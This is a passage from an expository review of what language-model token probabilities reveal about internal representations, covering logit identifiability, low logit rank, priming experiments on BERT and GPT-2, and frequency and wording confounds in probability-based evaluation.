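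All of this applies only to the final hidden state. If one layer's output changed and the next layer reversed the change, the rest of the computation would stay the same, as in Anderson's argument. A model's architecture limits which changes are possible, but Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem.

### When probabilities nearly match

Two separately trained models never assign exactly the same probabilities. Researchers often measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

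$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero if the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical. Each term is weighted by $p(y)$, so even a large disagreement about an improbable token contributes little. Nielsen and colleagues prove that for any positive KL divergence, however small, two models can be at least that close and still have final hidden states that are far from any linear relation.

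1. Give all the unembedding vectors the same length but different directions. Put each hidden state closer in angle to one token's vector than to any other, so that this token is the most probable. The states then form clusters, one for each token.
2. Build a second model by exchanging directions among the tokens. Move each cluster along with its token's vector, so that every state keeps its length and its angle to that vector.
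3. Choose an exchange that gives the clusters different neighbours, so that no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.
4. Lengthen the unembedding vectors in both models without moving the hidden states. The most probable token's lead grows, and its probability approaches 1 in both models. The KL divergence approaches zero.

An example with four tokens shows why this works. In the first model, the vectors for "bird", "fish", "tool" and "fruit" point right, up, left and down, with one hidden state of length 1 in each direction. The second model swaps "fish" and "tool". The states for "bird" and "tool" are therefore opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second. Any linear map would keep them opposite, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

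| Length of unembedding vectors | Probability of the top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 |

When the length is 10, both models almost always answer "bird" after a text that calls for it, and they differ only in the probabilities of the alternatives. "Fish" has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 in the first model and 1 in 500 million in the second. A user who could only sample answers would need about 22,000 samples, on average, to see "fish" once from the first model. A user with access to the log probabilities would see the difference immediately, because the surprisal of "fish" is 14.4 bits in the first model and 28.9 bits in the second.

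In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.887 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' hidden states, which is 1 when a linear map connects them, never rose above 0.001.

The theorem proves that such pairs of models exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. It also depends on outputs in which one token is almost certain. Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible in language, so the remaining probabilities can differ. However, many texts have several plausible continuations, and these constrain the hidden states more.

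### A stricter distance between models

Since KL divergence neglects improbable tokens, Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance that gives every token the same importance. For a token $y$, its main ingredient is

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]}$$

The variance is over texts. $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation of $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x)$, which puts the two models on a common scale. The full distance takes the largest such value over nearly all tokens, does the same with the roles of texts and tokens reversed, and adds two minor terms. In the simulation, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

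If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most $2d\epsilon$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden states. A dissimilarity of 0 means the representations are equivalent up to the permitted linear maps. The bound is informative only if $2d\epsilon$ is below 1, which requires a distance below 0.25 when $d$ is 2 and below about 0.00012 for Llama-3.1-8B, where $d$ is 4,096. Close outputs can therefore guarantee similar representations, but the theorem in its present form is of little practical use for a large language model.

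In the first of two experiments on trained networks, Nielsen and colleagues used image classifiers with hidden states of length 2, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs reached almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55.

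This resembles the exchange of clusters in the proof, but the two networks' outputs were not close. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, higher than in any row of the simulation. The experiment therefore shows that equally accurate models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly identical probabilities can. Each of the ten clusters can also have only a few neighbours in two dimensions, a problem that the thousands of dimensions in a language model may reduce.

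In the second experiment, networks classified points on a plane by angle. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Wider networks had outputs that were closer to each other by the new distance, and more similar representations. If this holds for language models, large ones trained on the same data might have more similar representations than the theorem requires. But these networks were tiny, and the experiment did not involve language.

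### The softmax bottleneck

Logits determine how many dimensions the final hidden states use, even though they do not determine similarity. A table of logits can have a row for every text and a column for every token. Each row is the product of a hidden state and the unembedding matrix. If hidden states have length 1,600, every row of the table is a weighted sum of the matrix's 1,600 rows, even with 50,000 columns and millions of texts. The table's rank, which is the smallest number of rows needed to produce all the others as weighted sums, is therefore at most 1,600.

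Zhilin Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in 2017, because it prevents a model from producing every possible pattern of probabilities. The limit also exposes information about closed models. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) mentions a 2024 attack that recovered the length of the hidden states and the unembedding matrix of commercial models. An outsider who collects enough complete sets of logits can count how many are independent. They can determine the unembedding matrix only up to a linear map, for the same reason as in the robin and penguin example.

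### Logits over longer continuations

The softmax bottleneck concerns one token at a time. Golowich and colleagues extend the table to longer continuations. Each row now stands for a history $h$, the text so far. Each column stands for a future $u$, a possible continuation, together with a token $z$ that might follow it. The entry is the logit of $z$ after $h$ and $u$ together, minus the average over the vocabulary $V$:

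$$\ell(z \mid hu) = \log P(z \mid hu) - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{z'} \log P(z' \mid hu)$$

For example, the history might be "The robin left its nest and", the future "began to" and the token "fly". Each row contains the model's predictions for many possible continuations of one history. If all the rows are weighted sums of $r$ basic rows, then $r$ numbers are enough to summarise any history for predicting what follows.

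$r$ can be large despite the softmax bottleneck. Suppose that each history contains one of 1,000 passwords, each future repeats one of them, and the model raises the logit of "correct" only when the two match. The next-token logits vary along a single direction, so their table has rank 1. But each history matches a different future, so no row is a weighted sum of the others and the extended table has rank 1,000.

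Golowich and colleagues computed parts of this table for five trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: two sizes of OLMo, a Llama, a Gemma and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They cut passages from sources including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code into up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. A full table of that size would have about 10 trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each future. Keeping 200 tokens, or 50 random ones, gave similar results.

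None of the tables had an exactly low rank, so the question was how well a table of low rank could approximate them. The singular values of a matrix measure how much each successive dimension contributes. They approximately followed a power law:

$$\sigma_i \approx C \, i^{-\alpha}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value. For OLMo-7b, $\alpha$ was about 0.536, and for most of the other tables it was also slightly above 0.5. This threshold matters because the squared error left after $r$ dimensions is the sum of $\sigma_i^2$ over all the remaining ones. If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the sum stays finite however large the table grows, so a fixed number of dimensions can achieve a given relative error. If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the necessary number grows in proportion to the table. An OLMo-1b model with no training had an exponent of about 0.374, so training produces the low rank.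 It emerged early in training, after which the approximation slowly became somewhat worse.

"Low rank" may suggest more compression than these numbers support. With $\alpha = 0.536$, the relative error shrinks in proportion to $r^{-0.036}$, so halving it would take about 200 million times as many dimensions. In a follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) instead measured the average absolute error in the logits of OLMo2-1b. It fell roughly as $r^{-0.1}$, so going from 5 to 500 dimensions would remove just over a third of the error.

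The extrapolation to all possible texts is also uncertain. Golowich and colleagues found nearly the same power law in tables with 2 to 16 times fewer entries, and they expect it to hold for larger ones. But they also report that the fitted exponent tends to decrease slightly as the table grows, and a small decrease from 0.536 would bring it to the threshold.

### What the rank does not determine

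A low rank limits how much a model's predictions can depend on the history, but many mechanisms can satisfy the same limit. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has an exact rank of at most $r$ if and only if a much simpler system can reproduce its probabilities. This system keeps a state of $r$ numbers and, after each token, multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the token and its position in the text. A transformer doesn't update a single state in this way, since its attention blocks use information from all the earlier positions. The equivalence is another example of Anderson's argument that different representations and processes can produce the same outputs.

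The rows of the table can still provide a measure of similarity that depends only on outputs. Golowich and colleagues took a history and looked for the other history with the closest row. The closest match to a passage about an airstrip in Nigeria was a passage about an air base in Canada. A passage about airline deregulation was matched with one about a party's ties to other Green parties, which is harder to explain. They judged that most of the pairs they list are related in meaning.

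Relations between rows were also fairly stable. When Golowich and colleagues shuffled the tokens among the futures to make nonsense, the weighted sums that related histories to one another before the shuffle still tended to hold. Different trained models also shared many of these relations, far more than chance would produce. This suggests that the relations come from the texts and what models learn about them, not just from one architecture. But two histories with similar rows need not have similar hidden states, so how closely the two kinds of similarity agree in trained models has to be measured.

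## Experiments that infer stored knowledge from token probabilities

Patterns in token probabilities can make some accounts of how a model organises its knowledge more plausible than others. They cannot prove any account, because two models can produce the same probabilities but organise knowledge differently. To look for such patterns, researchers have adapted experiments that psychologists designed for people, measuring log probability instead of response time.

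### The priming effect as a difference in log probability

To test a model for priming, researchers put a related or an unrelated prime into the text and compare the probability of the same target after each. If $t$ is the target, $r$ the related prime, $u$ the unrelated prime and $c$ the rest of the text, the priming effect is

$$\text{PE} = \log P(t \mid r, c) - \log P(t \mid u, c)$$

Suppose a model gives "pilot" a probability of 1/16 after "Airplane. I want to become a" and 1/64 after "Table. I want to become a". In base-2 logarithms, the effect is −4 − (−6) = 2 bits, so the related prime makes "pilot" four times as probable. As in the human experiments, both prompts use the same target, so its length and frequency cannot explain the difference. If the target has several tokens, researchers add their log probabilities, so the same formula also works for whole sentences.

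Substituting log probability for response time assumes that the two are comparable, which is reasonable because people read words with high surprisal more slowly. But there is no theory for converting a fourfold change in probability into milliseconds, so researchers usually compare the direction of effects in people and models rather than their size.

### Semantic priming in BERT

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) made this comparison with two sizes of BERT in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*. They took 2,112 target words, each with a related and an unrelated prime, from Hutchison and colleagues' (2013) human priming data. Each target appeared in eleven sentences. Some sentences almost determined the missing word, while a neutral one ("the last word of this sentence is") gave no clue.

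BERT showed clear priming in the neutral sentence, which gave little information, and the effect shrank as the other sentences became more constraining. People also show less priming in constraining sentences. In the neutral sentence, synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category had larger effects than other kinds of pair, such as "leaf" and "tree".

In the most constraining sentences, a related prime often made the target less probable. For example, the target was "painting" in a sentence about what a young artist spent many hours a day doing. The larger BERT gave "painting" a probability of 0.79 after the unrelated prime "champagne" but only 0.10 after "drawing", an effect of about −3 bits. The probability of "drawing" itself rose from 0.06 to 0.88.

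"Drawing" and "painting" are probably so alike to BERT that it predicted the prime in the target's place, so the result does not show that BERT stores them far apart. The sign of a priming effect therefore depends on competition between words as well as on how closely they are related, and comparisons between pairs are only fair if their sentences are equally constraining. Comparing BERT with people pair by pair is also difficult because the human effects for individual pairs are unreliable.

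### Structural priming without shared words

Related words often appear together in text, so BERT may have learned only which words occur together. Structural priming avoids much of this problem, because a prime and a target can share a grammatical structure without sharing any words. English speakers can say "The guest threw the pot to the lady", with a prepositional object, or "The guest threw the lady the pot", with a double object. After hearing one structure, they are more likely to use it again with different words.

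Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, tested models on Prime-LM, their collection of about 1.3 million sentence pairs. In its main set, the prime and target share no nouns or verbs, and none of their nouns and verbs are associated in a test where people name the first word that comes to mind. For example, the target "The professor sent the tea to the band" follows either "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" or "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". The articles and prepositions also differ, but only the first prime contains a preposition, so a model could partly rely on that.

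GPT2-large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, usually gave the target a higher probability after the matching prime. If the prime had no effect, this would happen in about half of the pairs.

| Structure of the target | Pairs with a higher probability after the matching prime |
|---|---|
| Active | 60.5% |
| Passive | 81.0% |
| Prepositional object | 65.4% |
| Double object | 72.1% |

Only two of the eleven transformers in the main test, GPT2-large and GPT2-XL, had positive average effects for all four structures. Sinclair and colleagues used GPT2-large for their further experiments, so those results may overstate how strongly a typical model of the time responded to structure.

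One of these experiments made some noun phrases longer, as in "A lady with a red bag chased a minister". If GPT2-large had matched only the sequence of nouns, verbs and articles, the extra words should have disrupted the effect. The effect shrank in several conditions but stayed positive in all of them. This suggests that the model groups words into phrases to some extent, although it does not rule out a looser match between sequences.

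Another experiment used grammatical nonsense as primes, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate". The effect became negative for active and prepositional-object targets and shrank for the other two. Nonsense sentences still prime people, so the model's use of structure seems to depend more on meaning than people's does. Sinclair and colleagues also found much larger effects when the prime and target shared words. For active and double-object sentences, repeating only the articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs increased the effect most, although repeating such words has little effect on structural priming in people.

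### Which words carry the effect

A sentence's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so the priming effect is a sum too. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, used this to find where in the target the effect arises. For token $i$ of a target with structure $X$, they calculated

$$w_i = \log P(t_i \mid p_X, t_{<i}) - \log P(t_i \mid p_Y, t_{<i})$$

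where $p_X$ is the prime with the same structure, $p_Y$ is the prime with the other one and $t_{<i}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the target. Their models included GPT2-large and versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 billion parameters.

The calculation exposed a weakness in the sentence-level measure. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" begin with the same four words, which don't show which structure will follow. If a double-object prime makes those words more probable, the measure still rises for the double-object target and falls by the same amount for the prepositional target. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

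| Part of the target | Prepositional object | Double object |
|---|---|---|
| "The girl gave the" | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Remaining words | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Whole sentence | −0.1 | +0.9 |

Here both structures have the same effect from the point where they differ, but the totals suggest that only the double object has an effect. In the real data, the effects for the two structures were strongly negatively correlated, at between −0.72 and −0.77, and only 26 to 38 per cent of items had a positive effect for both. When Jumelet and colleagues left out the shared opening, the correlation for the chat version of Llama 2 weakened from −0.76 to −0.52, so the opening accounted for only part of the imbalance.

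The effects were most consistent at the start of the second noun phrase, which is "to" in the prepositional sentence and the last "the" in the double-object one. The noun before it already indicates the structure, since people usually give a ball to a boy, not a boy to a ball. But the effect at that noun favoured one structure unless the prime and target shared a verb. Repeating a noun increased the effect only at the repeated noun.

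The effect was also larger when the prime had a high surprisal, and when its verb appeared in the structure that was less probable for that verb according to the model. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. An influential explanation is that people learn more from a sentence they did not expect. That explanation cannot apply directly to these models, because their parameters stay fixed while they process a prime. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that the models learned the pattern from text written by people who show it. Their regression, which also included similarity of meaning and shared words, explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effect. Shared words were the strongest predictor, and prepositions and articles accounted for a surprisingly large part of this.

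These experiments all measured the probability of a sentence that the researchers had chosen. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) instead examines the text that models generate after a prime. In hand-labelled completions, all three models used the prepositional object more often after an unrelated prepositional prime than with no prime. A prime with neither structure is a better baseline, because having no prime also means having no preceding text. Against that baseline, the differences were still positive but not statistically significant. The effect for double objects was much smaller.

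Jumelet and colleagues, who measured probabilities, found more priming for the double object than for the prepositional object. The models in the 2026 test showed more priming for the prepositional object, as people do. Because the structure that shows more priming depends on the measure used, a larger priming effect for one structure is poor evidence that a model represents that structure more strongly.

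### Typicality and inherited properties

The typicality results for sentences such as "A robin is a bird" did not show how much a model had learned beyond short sequences of words. In a second experiment from 2021, Misra and colleagues used a task that their word-counting program could not do, because it uses only the previous four tokens. They gave each model a premise with a made-up verb, such as "Robins can dax", and measured the log probability of "All birds can dax". People are more willing to draw such conclusions from typical members of a category, but the animal in the premise was too far back to affect the counting program's score.

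Models also tend to repeat phrases, which makes any conclusion with "can dax" more probable. To correct for this, Misra and colleagues scored the same conclusion about an unrelated category, and scored the original conclusion after premises with their words shuffled. These two scores explained 43 per cent of the variation in the models' scores. After a regression removed their influence, the models' scores still correlated with human typicality ratings at 0.27 to 0.45, over 12,180 premises and conclusions. This is better evidence than the direct test provides that typicality affects how a model extends information to a category. However, the correlations were modest, and larger models did no better.

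Collins and Quillian's hierarchy more specifically predicts that a member inherits the properties of its category. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested 22 models on 49,280 sentence pairs such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model was correct if "can fly" had a higher log probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin".

The researchers selected incorrect animals or objects in four ways. When the property was having stripes and the right answer was a zebra, the alternatives were a horse (close to the zebra in a taxonomy), a deer (shares many properties with it), a giraffe (used similarly in text) and a bat (chosen at random). Models did well when the alternative was random and much worse when it was similar to the right answer. The best score with similar alternatives was 76 per cent, by the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, while the weakest model scored 71 per cent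 with random ones. Accuracy was about the same for all three kinds of similarity.

The inheritance test introduced a made-up animal: "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." Average accuracy was 68.9 per cent, slightly above the 67.1 per cent for direct statements about animals. This accuracy may not reflect inheritance, because the models also answered correctly in 41.3 per cent of the cases where they had got the direct statement wrong. If a model does not favour "A robin can fly" over "A penguin can fly", it has no correct property for the wug to inherit.

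Misra and colleagues then added a second made-up animal, so that both robins and penguins appeared in the text and the model had to link each made-up name to the right bird.

| Order of the statements | Correct answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. | A wug can fly | 59.2% |
| A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. | A wug can fly | 47.2% |

A model that always attached the property to the most recent name would be right in the first order and wrong in the second. Measured accuracy averaged about 53 per cent over both orders, barely above chance. GPT-J scored up to 26 points below chance when the penguin came last. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, also scored below chance in that order, though on a small sample.

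These models date from 2022 or earlier, so their failures don't show what current models can do. The experiment is still a useful warning about method, because success in the simple version did not depend on inheritance. Separating knowledge from association is difficult in other models too. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) describes tests of 35 models, from families including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, on sentences about typical, improbable or impossible events. The critical word in each sentence was more or less closely related to its context. The models' probabilities did not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. To take an invented example, mending a sink with a leak is impossible and mending it with a spoon is only improbable, but "leak" is more closely related to sinks than "spoon" is.

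### Comparing numbers

Numbers allow a more exact prediction, because researchers know how far apart they are. People decide which of two numbers is larger more quickly when the difference between them is greater (the distance effect). For a given difference they are faster with small numbers (the size effect), and they are also faster when the ratio is greater (the ratio effect). All three would follow if people placed numbers on an internal line according to their logarithms, with the distance

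$$d(a,b) = |\log a - \log b|$$

With base 2, the numbers 1 and 2 are 1 unit apart on this line, but 8 and 9 are only 0.17 apart.

According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) found the same three effects in models' number representations in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) locates the effects in the vectors that a model looks up before it processes any context. This evidence concerns how number vectors are arranged, not token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether models compare numbers in a similar way.

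Evidence from probabilities is more mixed. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when GPT-3 compared the sizes of seven animals with similarly common names, its confidence in its answer rose with the difference in size. There was no such distance effect for months or letters. When asked directly which of two numbers was larger, GPT-3 always gave the right answer a probability close to 1, so no effect could appear. This is not evidence against a number line, and the difference between the logits of the two answers might still have varied with distance.

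The more recent *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) measured how accurately models compare numbers. A Llama model's accuracy rose from 75.2 per cent when one number was 5 per cent larger than the other to 89.2 per cent when it was three times as large. A Mistral model also arranged numbers logarithmically, but its accuracy depended on their absolute difference rather than their ratio. Both models arranged times and distances logarithmically too, yet performed at chance when comparing them. The paper concludes that a logarithmic arrangement is necessary but not sufficient for the behaviour. The results support only the claim that it is not sufficient, since testing whether it is necessary would require a model without it.

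An apparent number line may also come partly from spelling. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) used similarity judgements from six models and found a tension between treating digits as a number and treating them as a string of characters. For example, 199 and 200 are close in value but have no digits in common, while 199 and 999 share two digits in the same positions. An experiment needs both kinds of pair to distinguish the two forms of similarity.

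### Hierarchy, similarity or co-occurrence

A priming effect may come from a hierarchy of concepts, from a space in which similar concepts are close together, or just from how often words appear together. The last possibility is easy to state mathematically. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more probable a target is after a given prime than in general:

$$\text{pmi}(t, r) = \log \frac{P(t \mid r)}{P(t)}$$

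If we ignore the rest of the text, the priming effect equals $\text{pmi}(t, r) - \text{pmi}(t, u)$, because $P(t)$ cancels. A program that only stored how often each target follows each prime would therefore show semantic priming. The three accounts' predictions differ more in other experimental designs.

| Design | Hierarchy | Similarity space | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related or unrelated prime | More priming between nearby nodes | More priming between nearby vectors | More priming between words that often appear together |
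| Typical or atypical member of a category | No difference if all links are equally strong | Higher probability for typical members | Higher probability for members that texts often mention with the category |
| Wrong answers of different kinds | Most errors with taxonomic neighbours | Most errors with concepts that share properties | Most errors with words from similar texts |
| Two made-up animals in either order | Correct in both orders | Correct if each name takes on the right animal's vector | No preference, or a preference for the nearest name |

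Semantic priming does not distinguish the accounts, and Misra and colleagues noted that synonyms and antonyms may have large effects in BERT simply because they often occur together. Typicality is evidence against a hierarchy with equally strong links but fits both other accounts. The COMPS results for different wrong answers don't distinguish the accounts either. Accuracy fell about equally for all of them, which is not surprising because a horse, for example, is close to a zebra in a taxonomy, shares many of its properties and appears in similar texts. The made-up animals distinguish the accounts most clearly, and the older models' results there favour association and recency over inheritance.

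The best evidence against the co-occurrence account is that structural priming persists when the prime and target share no words and contain no associated ones. Counts of word pairs cannot explain this, so the model must have learned something more general, such as classes of words and the orders in which they appear. The priming could still reflect a statistical pattern in the training text, because people tend to repeat structures when they write. Sinclair and colleagues found no notable priming in two models trained on text with its sentences in random order, which removes any pattern that runs from one sentence to the next. This fits the statistical explanation, but those models were not transformers, so their design may also have mattered.

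Priming with familiar grammar does not always extend to other abstract patterns. *Is the Computation of Abstract Sameness Relations Human-Like in Neural Language Models?* (Thoma and Roth, 2022) adapted an experiment in which infants hear three-syllable sequences with a pattern such as ABA and later distinguish new sequences that follow it from ones that don't. The models received 16 sequences of random tokens, such as "river hue river", followed by a sequence of new tokens. If the pattern had primed them, an ABA sequence should have had the lowest surprisal after ABA primes. In BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, ABB sequences had the lowest surprisal whatever the primes were. These models are small by current standards.

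Even a robust abstract priming effect does not establish a lasting link between stored items. When a person responds to a target, the prime has usually gone, so it must act through a change it left in the person's mind. In a language model, the prime is still part of the input, and the attention blocks can copy information from it directly. Sinclair and colleagues found weaker priming when other sentences came between prime and target. In people, this could mean that activation fades, but the whole prime was still in the model's input. Something in the parameters must make the prime relevant to the target, but it could just as easily be a general rule for using earlier text as a link between two particular items.

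In 2019, Grusha Prasad and colleagues took the prime out of the input. They trained a model further on sentences with one structure, then measured how much less surprising new sentences had become. Any effect must therefore come from the changed parameters. This is closer to long-term learning in people, but it measures how the model responds to new training, which is only indirect evidence of how its knowledge was organised before.

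## Frequency, wording and other confounds in token probabilities

A priming experiment compares the same target after two different primes, so the target's own properties cancel out. Many questions about knowledge, however, require comparing different targets. Testing whether a model links canaries more closely to birds or to animals, for example, requires comparing the probabilities of "bird" and "animal". But these words also differ in how common they are, how many synonyms they have and perhaps how many tokens they take. Each difference is a confound, a factor that varies along with the one under study and could produce the same result.

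### Word frequency

Common words are fairly probable in almost any context. Suppose a researcher gives a model the text "In the barn stood a" and compares the probabilities of "man" and "goat" as the next word. A neutral context, such as "There stood a", gives an estimate of how probable each word is without the barn. The numbers below are invented.

| Target | Probability after "In the barn stood a" | Probability after "There stood a" | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio (bits) |
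|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.020 | 0.010 | 2 | 1 |
| goat | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 8 | 3 |

In the barn context, "man" is five times as probable as "goat". But compared with the neutral context, the barn doubles the probability of "man" and makes "goat" eight times as probable, so "goat" ranks first by relative increase. The last column gives the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the target $t$ and the context $x$, which is $\log P(t \mid x) - \log P(t)$, where $P(t)$ is estimated from the neutral context.

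Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, applied this correction to multiple-choice questions. They found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave very unstable estimates of $P(t)$ when no text came before the answer, so they used a short neutral context that suited the task, such as "because" for questions about causes. The correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0 to 66.7 per cent on a common-sense test and from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on a set of science questions.

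The choice of neutral context determines what the correction removes. Suppose the researcher uses "On the farm stood a" instead, and the model gives "man" a probability of 0.010 and "goat" 0.004. The ratios are now 2 and 1, so "man" ranks above "goat" again. Both results are valid, because the earlier ratios measure the effect of a barn compared with no setting, while these measure its effect compared with a farm.

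The same choice arises with data from people. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) gives an example in which 94 per cent of people answer "push" when asked for the first word that "shove" brings to mind. "Push" makes up only 0.05 per cent of the answers to all cue words, so the PMI is about 10.9 bits. That 0.05 per cent is the word's frequency in a word-association test, which may differ from its frequency in ordinary text. Woodrow and Piech asked language models to estimate both probabilities, and the models' estimates of the overall frequency were the main source of error in two of the three datasets.

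PMI also favours rare targets. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/P(t)$, which is 100 for "man" in the table and 2,000 for "goat". In the word-association data, the variance of $\log P(t)$ was almost four times that of $\log P(t \mid x)$, and ranking pairs by the rarity of the target alone had a correlation of 0.86 with ranking them by PMI. A researcher who ranks targets by PMI may therefore replace a bias towards common words with a bias towards rare ones. Choosing targets of similar frequency from the start is safer, because the correction then has little effect on the ranking.

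### When the correction removes knowledge

A model may give "robin" a high probability after "The bird in the garden was a" because robins are common garden birds. A researcher who uses that sentence as the neutral context subtracts this knowledge about the world.

Holtzman and colleagues found three datasets on which the correction did not consistently help. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it reduced the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent. Many of the correct answers were stock phrases, such as one about ocean water evaporating and condensing into clouds. That phrase is familiar partly because it is true, so its familiarity is evidence that the answer is correct.

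The correction also reduced accuracy from 57.6 to 53.5 per cent on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many of the wrong continuations were strange whatever came before them. The correction removes this clue because it cancels out how natural a continuation is by itself. Whether to subtract frequency therefore depends on whether the frequency could come from the knowledge under study.

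### Fact frequency

Comparing against a neutral context corrects for how common a word is, but not for how often the training text states a fact. If the text often mentions that canaries are birds but rarely that they have skin, "bird" will have a high PMI after "canary" and "skin" a low one. Carol Conrad raised the same objection to the original canary experiment. A model that has stored common statements and one that reasons from a hierarchy of categories can give the same answers about common facts.

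ARC gives an idea of how large this effect might be. Its Challenge set contains questions that a retrieval program and a word co-occurrence program both got wrong. Without any correction, the largest GPT-3 answered 73.5 per cent of the Easy questions correctly but only 40.2 per cent of the Challenge ones. The Challenge questions may also be harder in other ways, so fact frequency probably explains only part of the difference.

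One control is to test facts that are rare in the training text. Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) did this for Greek grammar in *MORFES*, because a model may produce the correct form of a common verb by recalling it rather than by applying a rule. They measured word frequency on the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of occurrences per billion words, and preferred words at 3 or below, which occur at most once per million words. Only 8 of their 500 items used a word at 4 or above. For verbs, they added up the frequencies of several forms, because the dictionary form of a common verb can be rare.

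They took these frequencies from film and television subtitles, which can only approximate a model's training data. A word at 3 on the Zipf scale would still occur about 10,000 times in 10 billion words of Greek, though each of its forms would be rarer. Invented words like "wug" rule out recall, but they can introduce a frequency effect of their own. Perros and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leonie Weissweiler and others in which models replaced an invented word with a form of a common real one.

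### Several names for the same thing

A model assigns probabilities to strings of characters, so the probability of an answer with several names is divided among them. Suppose a model gives "NYC" a probability of 0.30, "New York City" 0.25 and "Chicago" 0.35. "Chicago" is the most probable string, although New York has 0.55 in total. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" but "U.S. of A." below it.

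One way to control for wording is to add up the probabilities of all the names for the same thing, but some names overlap. Every continuation that begins with "New York City" also begins with "New York", so adding both would count the probability of "New York City" twice. Longer answers have too many possible wordings to list.

Another control is to reverse the question so that the target stays the same. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 as the reason why a bar closed, and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20. When the times came first and the target was "the bar closed", the target's log probability was about −12 for both times. Holtzman and colleagues reversed a whole dataset and concluded that competition was the main reason why raw probabilities had done worse than PMI. Their results only partly support this, because raw probabilities did better on the reversed questions in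 four of the eight model sizes, the same in one and worse in three, including the two largest. The reversed sentences may have been less natural, which could have hidden some of the benefit of reversing.

A stronger test compares models that have learned the same facts in different words. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 1 billion parameters each, one on English text and the other on a Spanish translation of it. They then tested each model on ARC Easy in the language it was trained on.

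| How the answer is scored | English model | Spanish model |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of each option | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| Log probability divided by number of characters | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Log probability divided by number of tokens | 65.7% | 57.7% |
| PMI | 61.2% | 56.9% |
| The model writes its own answer | 33.1% | 33.2% |

The English model led by 4 to 8 points on every score based on probabilities, but the two models were equal when they wrote their own answers. If the translation preserved the facts, the gap must come largely from the wording of the options. Neither PMI nor dividing by length removed it.

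Janeiro and colleagues propose giving each option up to six wordings and using the most probable one. This reduced the gaps between matched models by 14 to 96 per cent, depending on the test. In another experiment, they replaced only the correct answer with its most probable wording. Accuracy rose by about 8 points in the smallest model and 14 in the larger ones. They take this as evidence that many errors come from unfamiliar wording. But the most probable of six wordings is always at least as probable as the original, so the replacement would have favoured the correct answer anyway. Rewording only the wrong answers reduced accuracy by 12 to 13 points. A fair comparison requires the same number of wordings for every option.

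### Word length and token boundaries

A word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so words with more tokens tend to be less probable. Researchers often control for this by dividing the log probability by the number of tokens. Doing so raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.6 to 77.2 per cent. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the division works partly because tokens are roughly equal in frequency, so an answer's length indicates how rare it is.

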